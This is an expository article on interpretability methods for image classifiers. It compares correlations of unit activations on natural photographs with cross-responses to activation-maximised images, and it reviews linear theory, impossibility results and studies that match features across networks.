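# Relations between features in vision models: evidence from natural images and from optimised images

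## What a relation between features is, and two ways to measure it

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each of a fixed set of categories. It does this through layers of simple computing elements, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those elements compute. They often study one element at a time, finding the pictures that activate it most and giving it a name such as "curve detector" or "dog-head detector". But elements can also be related to one another. Two may be near copies, or a class score may rise together with a detector for watermarks, which have nothing to do with the class. Researchers look for such relations in two main ways. They can run a large collection of photographs through the network and record which elements are active together, or synthesise images that activate one element as strongly as possible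 and record how the other elements respond. The two methods sometimes give different answers about the same pair of elements.

### Units, activations and features

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two outputs of ResNet18, a classifier with a 2016 design that was trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 labelled classes). The outputs stand for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", two breeds of sled dog that look much alike.

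Each of these outputs is a *unit*, a function that takes an image and returns one number, the unit's *activation*. For an output unit, the activation is the logit, the raw score for the class before the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Inside such a network, a unit is usually a channel, a filter that the network applies at every position of the image. A channel produces a map of numbers, which researchers reduce to one by taking the average or the maximum. A *layer* is a set of units at the same depth that share the same kind of computation.

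A *feature* is the visual property to which a unit responds, and it may differ from the unit's label. When Bykov and colleagues plotted the husky unit's activation over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the highest activation came from a picture of several dogs in the class "dogsled". Snowy backgrounds were also associated with high activation. A unit can also have more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Partly for this reason, much recent work studies directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, and a sparse autoencoder can learn directions from the layer's activations. Both ways of measuring relations apply to directions without change.

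### Likeness, exclusion and influence

"The husky and malamute units are related" could mean at least three things.

A relation between two units could mean that they respond alike, so that images that raise one unit's activation also raise the other's. Co-activation, in which two units are strongly active on the same image, is direct evidence of this but weaker evidence that the units share a feature. *Zoom In* points out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate highly even though they detect different things.

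A relation between two units could mean that they exclude each other. Exclusion is easily confused with likeness. The logits for two sled-dog breeds can rise together on any picture of a sled dog, but their probabilities compete, because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one. Co-activation is a poor measure of exclusion. Suppose that two units are each active on 1 per cent of images, and never on the same image. If each is coded as on or off, their correlation is −p/(1 − p) with p = 0.01, or about −0.01. Unrelated units would give 0, and on 50,000 images chance alone shifts a correlation by about 0.004 in either direction. Perfect exclusion between two rarely active units therefore barely shows in their correlation. Where it does show, the reason may be that no photograph in the collection happens to include what both units respond to.

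The sentence could also mean that one unit influences the other, so that changing the first changes the second. Influence runs through the network's weights, where a positive weight from an earlier unit excites a later one and a negative weight inhibits it. In InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors traced two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step before later units combine them. The husky and malamute logits cannot influence each other in this way because they are both in the last layer, with no weight between them. Whatever they have in common comes from earlier units that feed both. Co-activation cannot establish influence, because a correlation has no direction and does not distinguish a direct connection from an indirect one. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*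 (2017) gives both reasons in its review of the same problem in biological neurons.

Published measures do not always distinguish these claims. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) maps a network using the absolute value of the correlation between channels, so channels that respond alike get the same kind of link as channels that respond oppositely. Features can also be related geometrically, when their directions in a layer point the same way. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compared geometric similarity with co-activation in DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, using a dictionary of concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Across pairs of concepts, the two measures correlated at only 0.28, so one accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in the other, and closeness in the dictionary is often a poor guide to which concepts activate together. Some pairs,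 such as vertical and horizontal lines or white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions.

### Measuring with photographs

The natural-image method begins with N photographs. The researcher runs each one through the network and writes down the activation of every unit of interest, which gives each unit a list of N numbers. Units differ in scale, so the next step is to standardise each list: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. For the husky unit h and the malamute unit m, the Pearson correlation is then

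r = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ h(x) · m(x),

with the sum running over all the photographs x. It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when one is the mirror image of the other. To draw maps or find clusters, one needs a distance, and Bykov and colleagues give the usual conversion, the Pearson distance

d = √((1 − r)/2).

Identical units are at distance 0, uncorrelated units at about 0.71 and exactly opposed units at 1.

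Because r is a sum of products, a few extreme images can strongly affect it. ImageNet's validation set holds 50 photographs of each class. If both units' activations were seven standard deviations above their means on the hundred photographs of huskies and malamutes, those images alone would add about 0.1 to r, although they make up one five-hundredth of the collection. The Spearman correlation avoids this by replacing each activation with its rank before computing the same quantity. But it also gives the ordering of the two units' responses to teapots and lorries as much weight as their ordering on dogs. The better choice depends on whether the relation in question concerns the units' whole range or only their strong responses.

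Many researchers look at a unit's top images instead of computing the coefficient. These are commonly the nine images on which the unit is most active, and two units with similar sets are treated as related. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the weaknesses of this practice. The nine images may show only one of several kinds of image to which the unit responds, and the collection may not contain the informative images. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a unit is active on a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. One can also get a number from the top images by feeding the husky unit's top images to the malamute unit and recording its activation, and the reverse. This is a cross-response, and Bykov and colleagues base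 their measure, the Extreme-Activation distance, on it.

### Measuring with synthesised images

Activation maximisation doesn't need a collection of images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced it as the problem of finding the image x, of a given overall magnitude, that maximises a chosen unit's activation a(x) while the network's weights stay fixed. For a first-layer unit, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the solution is an image proportional to the weights. Units in later layers have no such formula, so x has to be found by gradient ascent on a(x).

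The climb starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, gives the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, that is, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One then changes every pixel a little in the direction of its gradient and repeats:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t),

where ε is a small step size. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of their data and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. On small networks with handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images, nine different random starts led to roughly the same pattern for most units. On 20 × 20 patches that agreement already broke down.

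They also ran what may be the earliest cross-response test with optimised images. They fed each unit's pattern to the network and recorded every unit's activation in a table. The strong values lay on the diagonal, so most patterns were specific to the unit they came from. The off-diagonal entries are the ones that matter for studying relations. In CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. They treat this as a defect and recommend maximising the softmax probability instead, which favours images that excite one unit alone. That objective is unsuitable for measuring relations because it suppresses the cross-response.

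On a large modern network, the bare procedure fails, producing high-frequency noise that resembles nothing but still gives a very high activation. One cause is the large number of pixels in an image. Tiny changes to all of them, each in the direction that raises the activation, can add up to a large change in activation without forming any shape. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the pattern to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. These layers leave a checkerboard in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds some of it to the image. The three researchers say they do not fully understand the noise, but they connect it with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Networks trained against adversarial examples show the noise less often, which is consistent with this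 connection.

The remedies restrict the search, and they fall into three families.

Frequency penalties reduce the objective by an amount that grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at each step. They suppress noise but also real edges. Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these small changes build up. A learned prior constrains the image more strongly, because the researcher trains an image generator on photographs and searches only among the images it can produce. The results can look like photographs, but nobody can say with confidence which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

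Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaled so that every frequency had equal energy. They took 2,560 steps on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5 per cent and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that on a vision transformer this method gave images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have. They instead held the strength of each frequency at its average over ImageNet and optimised only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. Smoothness penalties and random transformations are still used. *SALVE* (2025) applies them to sparse-autoencoder features of image classifiers, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026)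 does much the same for features of diffusion models, which generate images.

### The case for optimisation, and its authors' reservations

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that optimisation separates "the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For example, photographs of huskies contain snow, so a search through photographs for the husky unit returns snow whether or not snow raises the activation. An optimised image starts as noise, and optimisation adds snow only if that raises the activation. Similarly, two units may correlate across photographs because one responds to dogs and the other to snow, in which case their cross-response to optimised images should be low.

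The argument is sound, but the cause it identifies is a cause of extreme activation. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), for example, an optimised image raised a brain-response model's prediction for a face-selective area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. What drives a unit to such levels may not be what changes its activation on ordinary pictures.

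The 2017 article is more careful about this than some of the work that cites it. Its main concern is a lack of diversity, because optimisation generally gives one strongly positive example, while a dataset shows the whole range from weak to strong responses and many kinds of image within it. For one GoogLeNet unit, the plain optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Adding a term to the objective that made several optimised images differ from one another produced some without eyes, and dog fur then seemed the better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close to fur. However, the added term can also make unrelated details appear. *Zoom In* later used optimised images to establish a causal link, and photographs to test how a unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of image also excites it.

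Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also ranked the methods by how strongly each restricts the image. From weakest to strongest, they are unregularised optimisation, frequency penalties, random transformations, learned priors and dataset search, which admits only existing images. Stronger restrictions make the images more realistic and more relevant to how the network works in use, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that weakly restricted images avoid. For example, a generator trained on photographs may well add snow behind a husky, and the malamute unit's response to that picture would then partly reflect the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for DINOv3, a much newer vision model, so better regularisers have not removed it.

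The 2017 article contains one experiment on relations between features. It optimises a single image for two units at once, and adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produces a black-and-white mosaic. It also moves gradually from one unit's objective to the other's, with an extra term to keep the intermediate images aligned. These images show how two features combine, but they are poor evidence that the features are alike, because a joint image may exist for units that have nothing in common, as with the mosaic. The article makes only modest claims for the technique, noting that it handles a few directions at a time when hundreds interact.

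Two ways to measure a relation remain, correlation across photographs and cross-response to optimised images, and they can disagree. Suppose that the husky and malamute units correlate strongly on ImageNet, but the malamute unit hardly responds to the optimised husky image. The correlation may come from the settings, since both dogs appear in snow and in front of sleds, or the optimised image may exaggerate some detail that no photograph contains. Conversely, suppose that two units are uncorrelated on photographs, but each responds strongly to the other's optimised image. The photographs may lack the pattern that the units share, or the same residue of noise in the optimised images may excite both units. In such cases, we need to decide which method to trust, and for which claims about the units.

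## What theory says each method can recover

When two units are linear, we can derive both measures mathematically, and even then they can disagree. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, like a first-layer unit before its output passes through any further function. Let x be the list of an image's pixel values, minus the average image of the collection, and let w be the list of the unit's weights. The unit's activation is then wᵀx.

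### Two linear units

For two linear units with weights w1 and w2, the covariance of their activations over a collection of images is

cov(a1, a2) = w1ᵀ S w2.

S is the covariance matrix of the images, a table with one row and one column for every pixel. Each entry measures how much two pixels vary together across the images, and the diagonal holds each pixel's variance. Dividing the two units' covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation r.

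The correlation between two units depends on the images as well as the network's weights, because S comes from the photographs. The same pair can therefore have quite different correlations on ImageNet and on X-rays. In neuroscience, *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) separates signal correlation, a property of the responses over an ensemble of stimuli, from noise correlation, the variability neurons share when the stimulus is fixed. A trained image classifier normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same image, so any correlation between its units is signal correlation.

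Now the optimised image. Among images of a fixed length |x|, the one that most excites a linear unit points along its weights, as Erhan and colleagues noted for first-layer units. If we feed unit 1's optimised image to unit 2, and divide the response by the highest response that unit 2 can give to any image of that length, we get

(w1ᵀ w2) / (|w1| |w2|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, and S does not appear in it.

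Two invented examples, worked out with simple arithmetic, show the difference. Each image has two pixels, left and right, and each pixel has a variance of 1.

Unit 1 has weights (1, 0) and responds only to the left pixel, while unit 2 has weights (0, 1) and responds only to the right. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so suppose these two correlate at 0.9. The units' activations then also correlate at 0.9, but their cross-response is 0 because their weight vectors are at right angles.

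(b) Unit 1 again has weights (1, 0), and unit 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8), so both read the left pixel. Suppose the pixels correlate at −0.75. The covariance of the activations is 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, so their correlation is also 0. The cross-response is 0.6.

In case (a), units that have no weight in common are related only through the photographs. In case (b), the right pixel in the photographs tends to be dark when the left is bright, so unit 2's two inputs cancel, which hides the relation between the units.

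Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. The correlation of 0.9 is the right measure for predicting whether the units in case (a) will be active together on more images of the same kind, and the cross-response of 0 would be misleading there. The cross-response is the right measure of whether the units compute the same thing. If the pixels varied independently and equally, as in white noise, S would be a multiple of the identity matrix and both measures would equal the cosine. For linear units, the disagreement therefore comes entirely from the structure of the photographs.

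### What else the photographs contain

A linear unit's weights can in principle be recovered from photographs, although the correlation coefficient does not recover them. To find what a cell responds to, neuroscientists often average the stimuli that came just before it fired. Correlated stimuli blur this spike-triggered average. For unit 1 in case (a), the average of the images, weighted by the unit's activation, is S w1 = (1, 0.9), as if the unit weighted both pixels almost equally. Multiplying by the inverse of S recovers the actual weights, w1 = (1, 0). *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) gives this correction as the condition for an unbiased estimate of a cell's linear part.

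A researcher could recover both units' weights in this way and then compute the angle between them without optimising anything. This works only if S has an inverse, which it lacks if the photographs never vary in some direction. For example, if the left and right pixels were always identical, no number of images could distinguish a unit that responds to the left pixel from one that responds to the right.

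### How the restriction on the image changes the answer

The cosine result depends on the rule that all images of the same length are equally admissible. Regularisers replace that rule with others, and for linear units we can work out how this changes the result.

Suppose the search covers only images that are equally probable under a Gaussian distribution with the photographs' covariance S, so that xᵀS⁻¹x is fixed instead of |x|. The optimised image for unit 1 then points along S w1, and unit 2's response to it, again as a fraction of unit 2's maximum, is exactly r. In case (a), the optimised image changes from (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, 0.9), and the cross-response rises from 0 to 0.9. In case (b), the cross-response falls from 0.6 to 0.

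This derivation covers only linear units, but it makes precise a trade-off that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in words. As a regulariser pulls optimised images towards the statistics of photographs, the cross-response moves away from the angle between the weights and towards the natural correlation. The method of Fel and colleagues also makes the cross-response depend on photographs. It holds each frequency at its average strength over ImageNet, so frequencies that are strong in ImageNet contribute more to the cross-response. Two studies that report cross-responses under different regularisers have therefore measured somewhat different quantities.

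### When the units are not linear

Most units in a classifier pass their weighted sum through a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The correlation then depends on the whole distribution of the images, not just on S.

Without the rectifier, two units with exactly opposite weights have a correlation of −1 on any collection of images. With it, at least one of them is always at zero, and the correlation is only −0.47 if the weighted sums follow a bell curve centred on zero. The rectifier also changes their cross-response from −1 to 0. Two units with weights at right angles would also have a cross-response of 0, so this value no longer distinguishes opposed units from unrelated ones.

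The correction by the inverse of S also fails for some stimuli. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* analysed a model cell that fires when a weighted sum of the stimulus, plus noise, passes a threshold. Correcting with the inverse covariance matrix removes the effect of the correlations if the stimuli are Gaussian. If they are not, an error remains even with unlimited data, and it grows with the strength of the nonlinearity. The paper's alternative is to search for the directions in stimulus space that are most informative about the firing. For a single simple cell, the estimate from about 50,000 spikes had a projection of 0.92 on the true weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. At a spike probability of 0.05 per frame, that many spikes requires roughly a million frames.

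Correlations between nonlinear cells can also depend on the images less than the linear formula would suggest. In *Transformation of stimulus correlations by the retina*, Simmons, Prentice and colleagues (2013) recorded from ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, while presenting stimuli as different as white noise and natural movies. The correlations between pairs of cells stayed similar, though purely spatial correlations in the stimulus tended to raise them. For cells whose receptive fields the researchers could measure, the properties of individual cells and changes in gain that opposed the changes in contrast largely explained this stability. A network with fixed weights does not adjust its gain from one dataset to the next as a retina does, so one can't assume that its correlations are equally stable. Outside the linear case, how much a correlation depends on the images has to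 be measured.

For optimised images, the nonlinearity means that there is no longer a single set of weights to find. Erhan and colleagues wrote out the gradient for a second-layer unit. If W holds the weights of the first-layer units and v holds the second-layer unit's weights on them, the gradient with respect to the image is

vᵀ D(x) W,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix of the first-layer units' sensitivities at image x. While no first-layer unit is saturated, the gradient points roughly along vᵀW and the unit behaves much like a linear one. When some of them saturate, their sensitivities fall towards zero and the gradient turns. Two second-layer units can therefore have nearly parallel gradients at one image and perpendicular gradients at another. A correlation averages over the region of image space where the photographs lie. The cross-response reflects a single point, which may be far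 from that region.

There may also be several such points. One pattern dominated for most units in Erhan and colleagues' small networks, but Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) designed a method for units that may respond to several different patterns. It searches for a batch of images at once, each of which must strongly activate the unit while differing as much as possible from the others. InceptionV1, for example, has a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A car detector would probably respond to an optimised image of a car front but not to one of a cat face, so the cross-response would depend on where the search ended.

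### Averaging and coverage

A correlation over photographs can miss a relation for two separate reasons, and they need different remedies.

Averaging over a collection of images can hide evidence that two units are related. Suppose that two units both detect some rare symbol, and that one photograph in a collection of 50,000 contains it. On that photograph, both units respond at 10 standard deviations above their means. The image adds 10 × 10 / 49,999, or about 0.002, to their correlation. That is about half the chance variation in a collection of this size, so the relation would go unnoticed.

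The other is coverage. Suppose instead that the symbol occurs in 1 of every 100,000 images in the population the researcher samples from. The probability that a collection of 50,000 images doesn't contain it is (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 61 per cent. No statistic computed on a collection without the symbol can reveal the relation.

Looking only at the most activating images solves the first problem. The photograph with the symbol would be at or near the top of both units' lists, so anyone comparing their nine top images would find it in both. This works less well as more images are selected. To compute their Extreme-Activation distance, Bykov and colleagues divide the collection into blocks and take the most activating image from each. In one of their examples, 50,000 images make 100 blocks of 500. The photograph with the symbol is then one of 100 selected images and adds 0.1 standard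 deviations to the second unit's average response, whereas in a set of nine it would add 1.1.

A measure that considers only the relevant images can serve the same purpose without ranking. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) studied how well a unit's activation matches a concept that people can name. Their framework also applies to two units if the "concept" is that the second unit is strongly active. In one of their simulations, the concept occurs in 1 image in 1,000. The unit counts as active on the 5 per cent of images that excite it most, and these include 90 per cent of the images with the concept.

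This strong relation is much easier to see in recall than in accuracy. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the concept are both present or both absent. From the simulation's probabilities, it is 0.951, against 0.949 for a unit with no relation to the concept. Recall, the share of the concept's images on which the unit is active, is 0.90, against 0.05 for an unrelated unit. Yan and colleagues found that accuracy converges fastest as the sample grows, even for the rare concept, but it converges to almost the same value with or without the relation. With 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, their bounds put the error at no more than 0.006 for accuracy and about 0.19 for recall. Even with the wider bound, recall separates the related unit from an unrelated one, because 0.90 and 0.05 are so far apart.

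None of this helps when no image in the collection contains the concept. Recall is then undefined, and the top nine images are only the highest-ranked of those available. A larger collection from the same source solves this if the pattern is rare, but not if the source lacks it entirely. For a pattern that occurs in 1 in 100,000 images, collecting about 300,000 would reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent.

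Bykov and colleagues give an example from CLIP, whose training images OpenAI has not released. The ImageNet images that most activated one unit in CLIP's last convolutional layer suggested the wrong concept. The unit's optimised image suggested *Star Wars*, which ImageNet has no pictures of. Two units that share a feature missing from ImageNet could look unrelated there, or related for the wrong reason. The example supports using optimised images when the training data is unavailable, although it concerns one unit's feature and not a relation between two units.

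Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that selecting extremes ignores whatever activates a unit moderately or lowers its activation. Comparing extremes would therefore not distinguish two units that respond similarly at the top of their range but differently over the rest of it.

### What a maximum leaves open

Optimisation avoids the coverage problem, but it returns only the extreme of a unit's response. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves that we can infer very little about the rest of the unit's behaviour from that extreme unless we already know a lot about the unit.

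The paper's set-up favours the method. An image is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation also lies between 0 and 1. The user receives the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, which real activation maximisation only approximates, and the activation on each. The user may then apply any rule, which the paper calls a decoder, to predict the activation on every other image from these four pieces of information. The score is the prediction's largest error on any image.

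Proposition 1 in the paper gives a baseline for prediction error. If the user ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation, the error is at most half the range. For a unit that runs from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5.

Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half a unit's range. It covers arbitrary functions, functions that a neural network can compute, functions that result from training a network to minimise its average loss, piecewise affine functions (made of flat or evenly sloping pieces, like the units of a ReLU network) and monotonic functions. For every decoder and every combination of extremes that occurs in one of these classes, the class contains a unit with exactly those extremes on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range.

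The proof works by constructing two functions that share their extremes, and with one-pixel images we can write them down. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs steadily from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 0.5, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. The user has the same information in both cases and must make the same prediction, so for one of the two functions the error at that point is at least 0.5. (The flat stretches mean that the extremes are not unique, but a slight tilt would make them so and hardly change the error.)

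Theorem 2 asks for less. The user no longer has to predict the activation, only whether it is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum. The same two functions defeat this as well, since at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues set out the results for a range of assumptions about the unit, from weak to strong:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation on a new image, exactly or approximately? | Can they predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
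|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a network trained to minimise average loss | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
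| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means that the extremes do not guarantee a good prediction. The prediction can still be right for a particular unit, because a decoder can always happen to guess that unit's function. Some entries also omit partial gains. For convex functions, the proof rules out only errors below a quarter of the range, rather than below half.

The limit on slope explains much of the table. In the one-pixel example, both functions have a slope of 2 where they climb. If the user knew that the slope never exceeds 1, only a straight line could rise from 0 to 1 in the available distance, so the extremes would determine the whole function. Adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers are unlikely to have such a limit.

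The entry for affine functions with several inputs differs from the linear cases above because the search is restricted differently. In those cases the image's length was fixed, and the optimised image revealed the direction of the weights. When each pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so it reveals only the signs. The paper's proof uses the two-pixel functions x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both reach their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1), so each responds fully to the other's optimised image. Yet they depend on different pixels, their weights are at right angles, and at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

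Geirhos and colleagues note that inputs are always bounded in practice, and that regularisation could restore reliable prediction in the affine case. Erhan and colleagues had already tried limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 on handwritten digits, and reported worse results than when they fixed the input's length.

### How far the theorems reach

The result does not depend on scoring each prediction at its worst point. If the first one-pixel function stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and the second reaches 1 by x = 0.01, they still share their extremes and are still monotonic and piecewise affine, but they differ by 0.99 on average over the interval. Any prediction is therefore wrong by about 0.5 on average for at least one of them.

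A more serious limit, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, is that the theorems concern the worst unit in a class, and a trained network may not contain such units. In their favour, the counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. How often it does so depends on the data and the training procedure, and they leave that as an open problem. They also accept that people can sometimes predict a real unit's behaviour from optimised images. They explain that the observer's assumptions happen to suit that unit, which the observer cannot know in advance. This is a sound argument that optimised images don't guarantee correct predictions, but a weaker reason to expect the predictions to fail, because if most units in trained networks were well behaved, the observer's assumptions would usually be right. Whether most units are well behaved is an empirical question,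 and the same researchers' measurements of how a network processes optimised images bear on it more directly than the theorems do.

The theorems are also about predicting a single unit on every possible image, while a claim about a relation can be much narrower. If the malamute unit responds strongly to the optimised husky image, that response is a measurement, and the theorems don't cast doubt on it. They undermine inferences from it to the units' behaviour on other images. The one-pixel functions illustrate this too. Each gives its maximum of 1 on the other's optimised image, so the cross-response is as high as it can be. But if all photographs lay between x = 0 and x = 0.5, the first unit would be at 0 on every one of them while the second varied freely, and no correlation would appear.

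Geirhos and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to a unit's most activating natural images, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points. The same reasoning applies to a whole collection of photographs, because two units can respond identically to all 50,000 images in a validation set and still respond differently to a new kind of image.

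A collection of photographs offers a guarantee for more images of the same kind. The central theorem of Yan and colleagues bounds the difference between a unit's measured match with a concept and its true match, simultaneously for every concept in a finite list. It assumes that the images are independent samples from one distribution, and the true match is the match over that whole distribution. When accuracy is the measure of match, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. With 50,000 images, 95 per cent confidence and 1,000 candidate concepts, it is about 0.01. Activation maximisation has no equivalent guarantee, because optimised images are not samples from any distribution that the network will meet in use.

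However large the sample, the guarantee covers only images from the distribution that was sampled. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a chest X-ray model in which a unit appears to represent lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. If the two always occurred together in the test images, the measured match with lung opacity would be high, and the guarantee would correctly apply to further images from the same source. The match could disappear at a hospital with different markings.

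## Relations observed on natural images, and what happens when the images change

Two separately trained networks share no weights, and channel 100 in one has no particular connection with channel 100 in the other. But both can process the same photographs, which is enough to correlate their channels' activations. The natural-image method can therefore show whether different networks have learned the same features, which we can't read directly from their weights beyond the first layer.

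### Matching units across networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the validation images correctly. The researchers then correlated every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another, across every position in every validation image. Counting positions separately makes the test stricter. A dog detector and a snow detector may both be active on the same photograph, but usually at different places, so they correlate less by position than by image.

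For each channel in the first network, Li and colleagues picked the most highly correlated channel in the second. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1, and the worst at about 0.3. Deeper in the network, good counterparts became rare:

| Layer | Channels | Share with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
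| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In the fourth layer, only about 30 of 384 channels had a counterpart by this standard, although the two networks had the same design, the same training images and almost the same accuracy.

The choice of a linear measure doesn't seem to explain this. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer did not change. A likelier explanation is that the networks divide the same features differently among their channels. One network might use six channels for faces and the other five, which would leave one channel without a partner. To test this, the researchers predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer,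 an average of 4.7 channels was enough, though the penalty raised the prediction error from 0.17 to 0.235. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 was enough. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

The high correlations are good evidence that two channels are interchangeable on photographs like ImageNet's. They are weaker evidence that the channels compute the same thing, because photographs can make channels with quite different weights correlate. This hardly matters in practice for a first-layer pair with a correlation of nearly 1, but for a pair at 0.6 we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it comes from the channels and how much from the photographs.

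### Maps of learned features

If networks spread the same features over different channels, matching directions makes more sense than matching channels. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) matched directions across three vision transformers trained differently: DINOv2, trained without labels; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet.

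Thasarathan and colleagues' autoencoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each of the three models, but all three share a single list of 6,144 concepts. Each training step picks one model at random and encodes its activations as a combination of a few concepts. Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activations from that combination, and training reduces the sum of the three errors. Training therefore favours concepts that help reconstruct the activations of all three models. They trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's training images and took their measurements on the validation images.

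A concept counts as firing for a model when its value on an image patch exceeds a threshold. One measure, firing entropy, shows whether a concept fires equally often in the three models, and more than 1,000 concepts reached the maximum. This is weak evidence of a shared feature, because a concept that fired on 1,000 patches in each model would reach the maximum even if it never fired on the same patch in two models.

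The co-fire proportion, a stricter measure, is the share of a concept's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both of the others on the same patch. It was between 0.5 and 0.8 for roughly the 100 most important concepts. The overall figures were 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. These are far above chance, since a concept that fired independently on 1 per cent of patches in each model would have a co-fire proportion of 0.0001. However, the universal autoencoder's training rewards agreement, while the training of the networks in *Convergent Learning* did not. The results on validation images show that the agreement extends to new photographs from ImageNet, but they do not show that each model would have yielded the same concepts by itself.

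Thasarathan and colleagues checked this by training a separate autoencoder for each model. Only 38 per cent of the shared concepts had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in the ViT's own dictionary, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's. They conclude that joint training may find concepts that separate training misses. But ordinary sparse autoencoders also learn different concepts when trained twice on the same model, so some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders.

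The study also reports that concepts that often co-fire contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over all concepts and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a concept that fires on many patches has more chances to co-fire and a higher average activation, which the researchers use to calculate its contribution.

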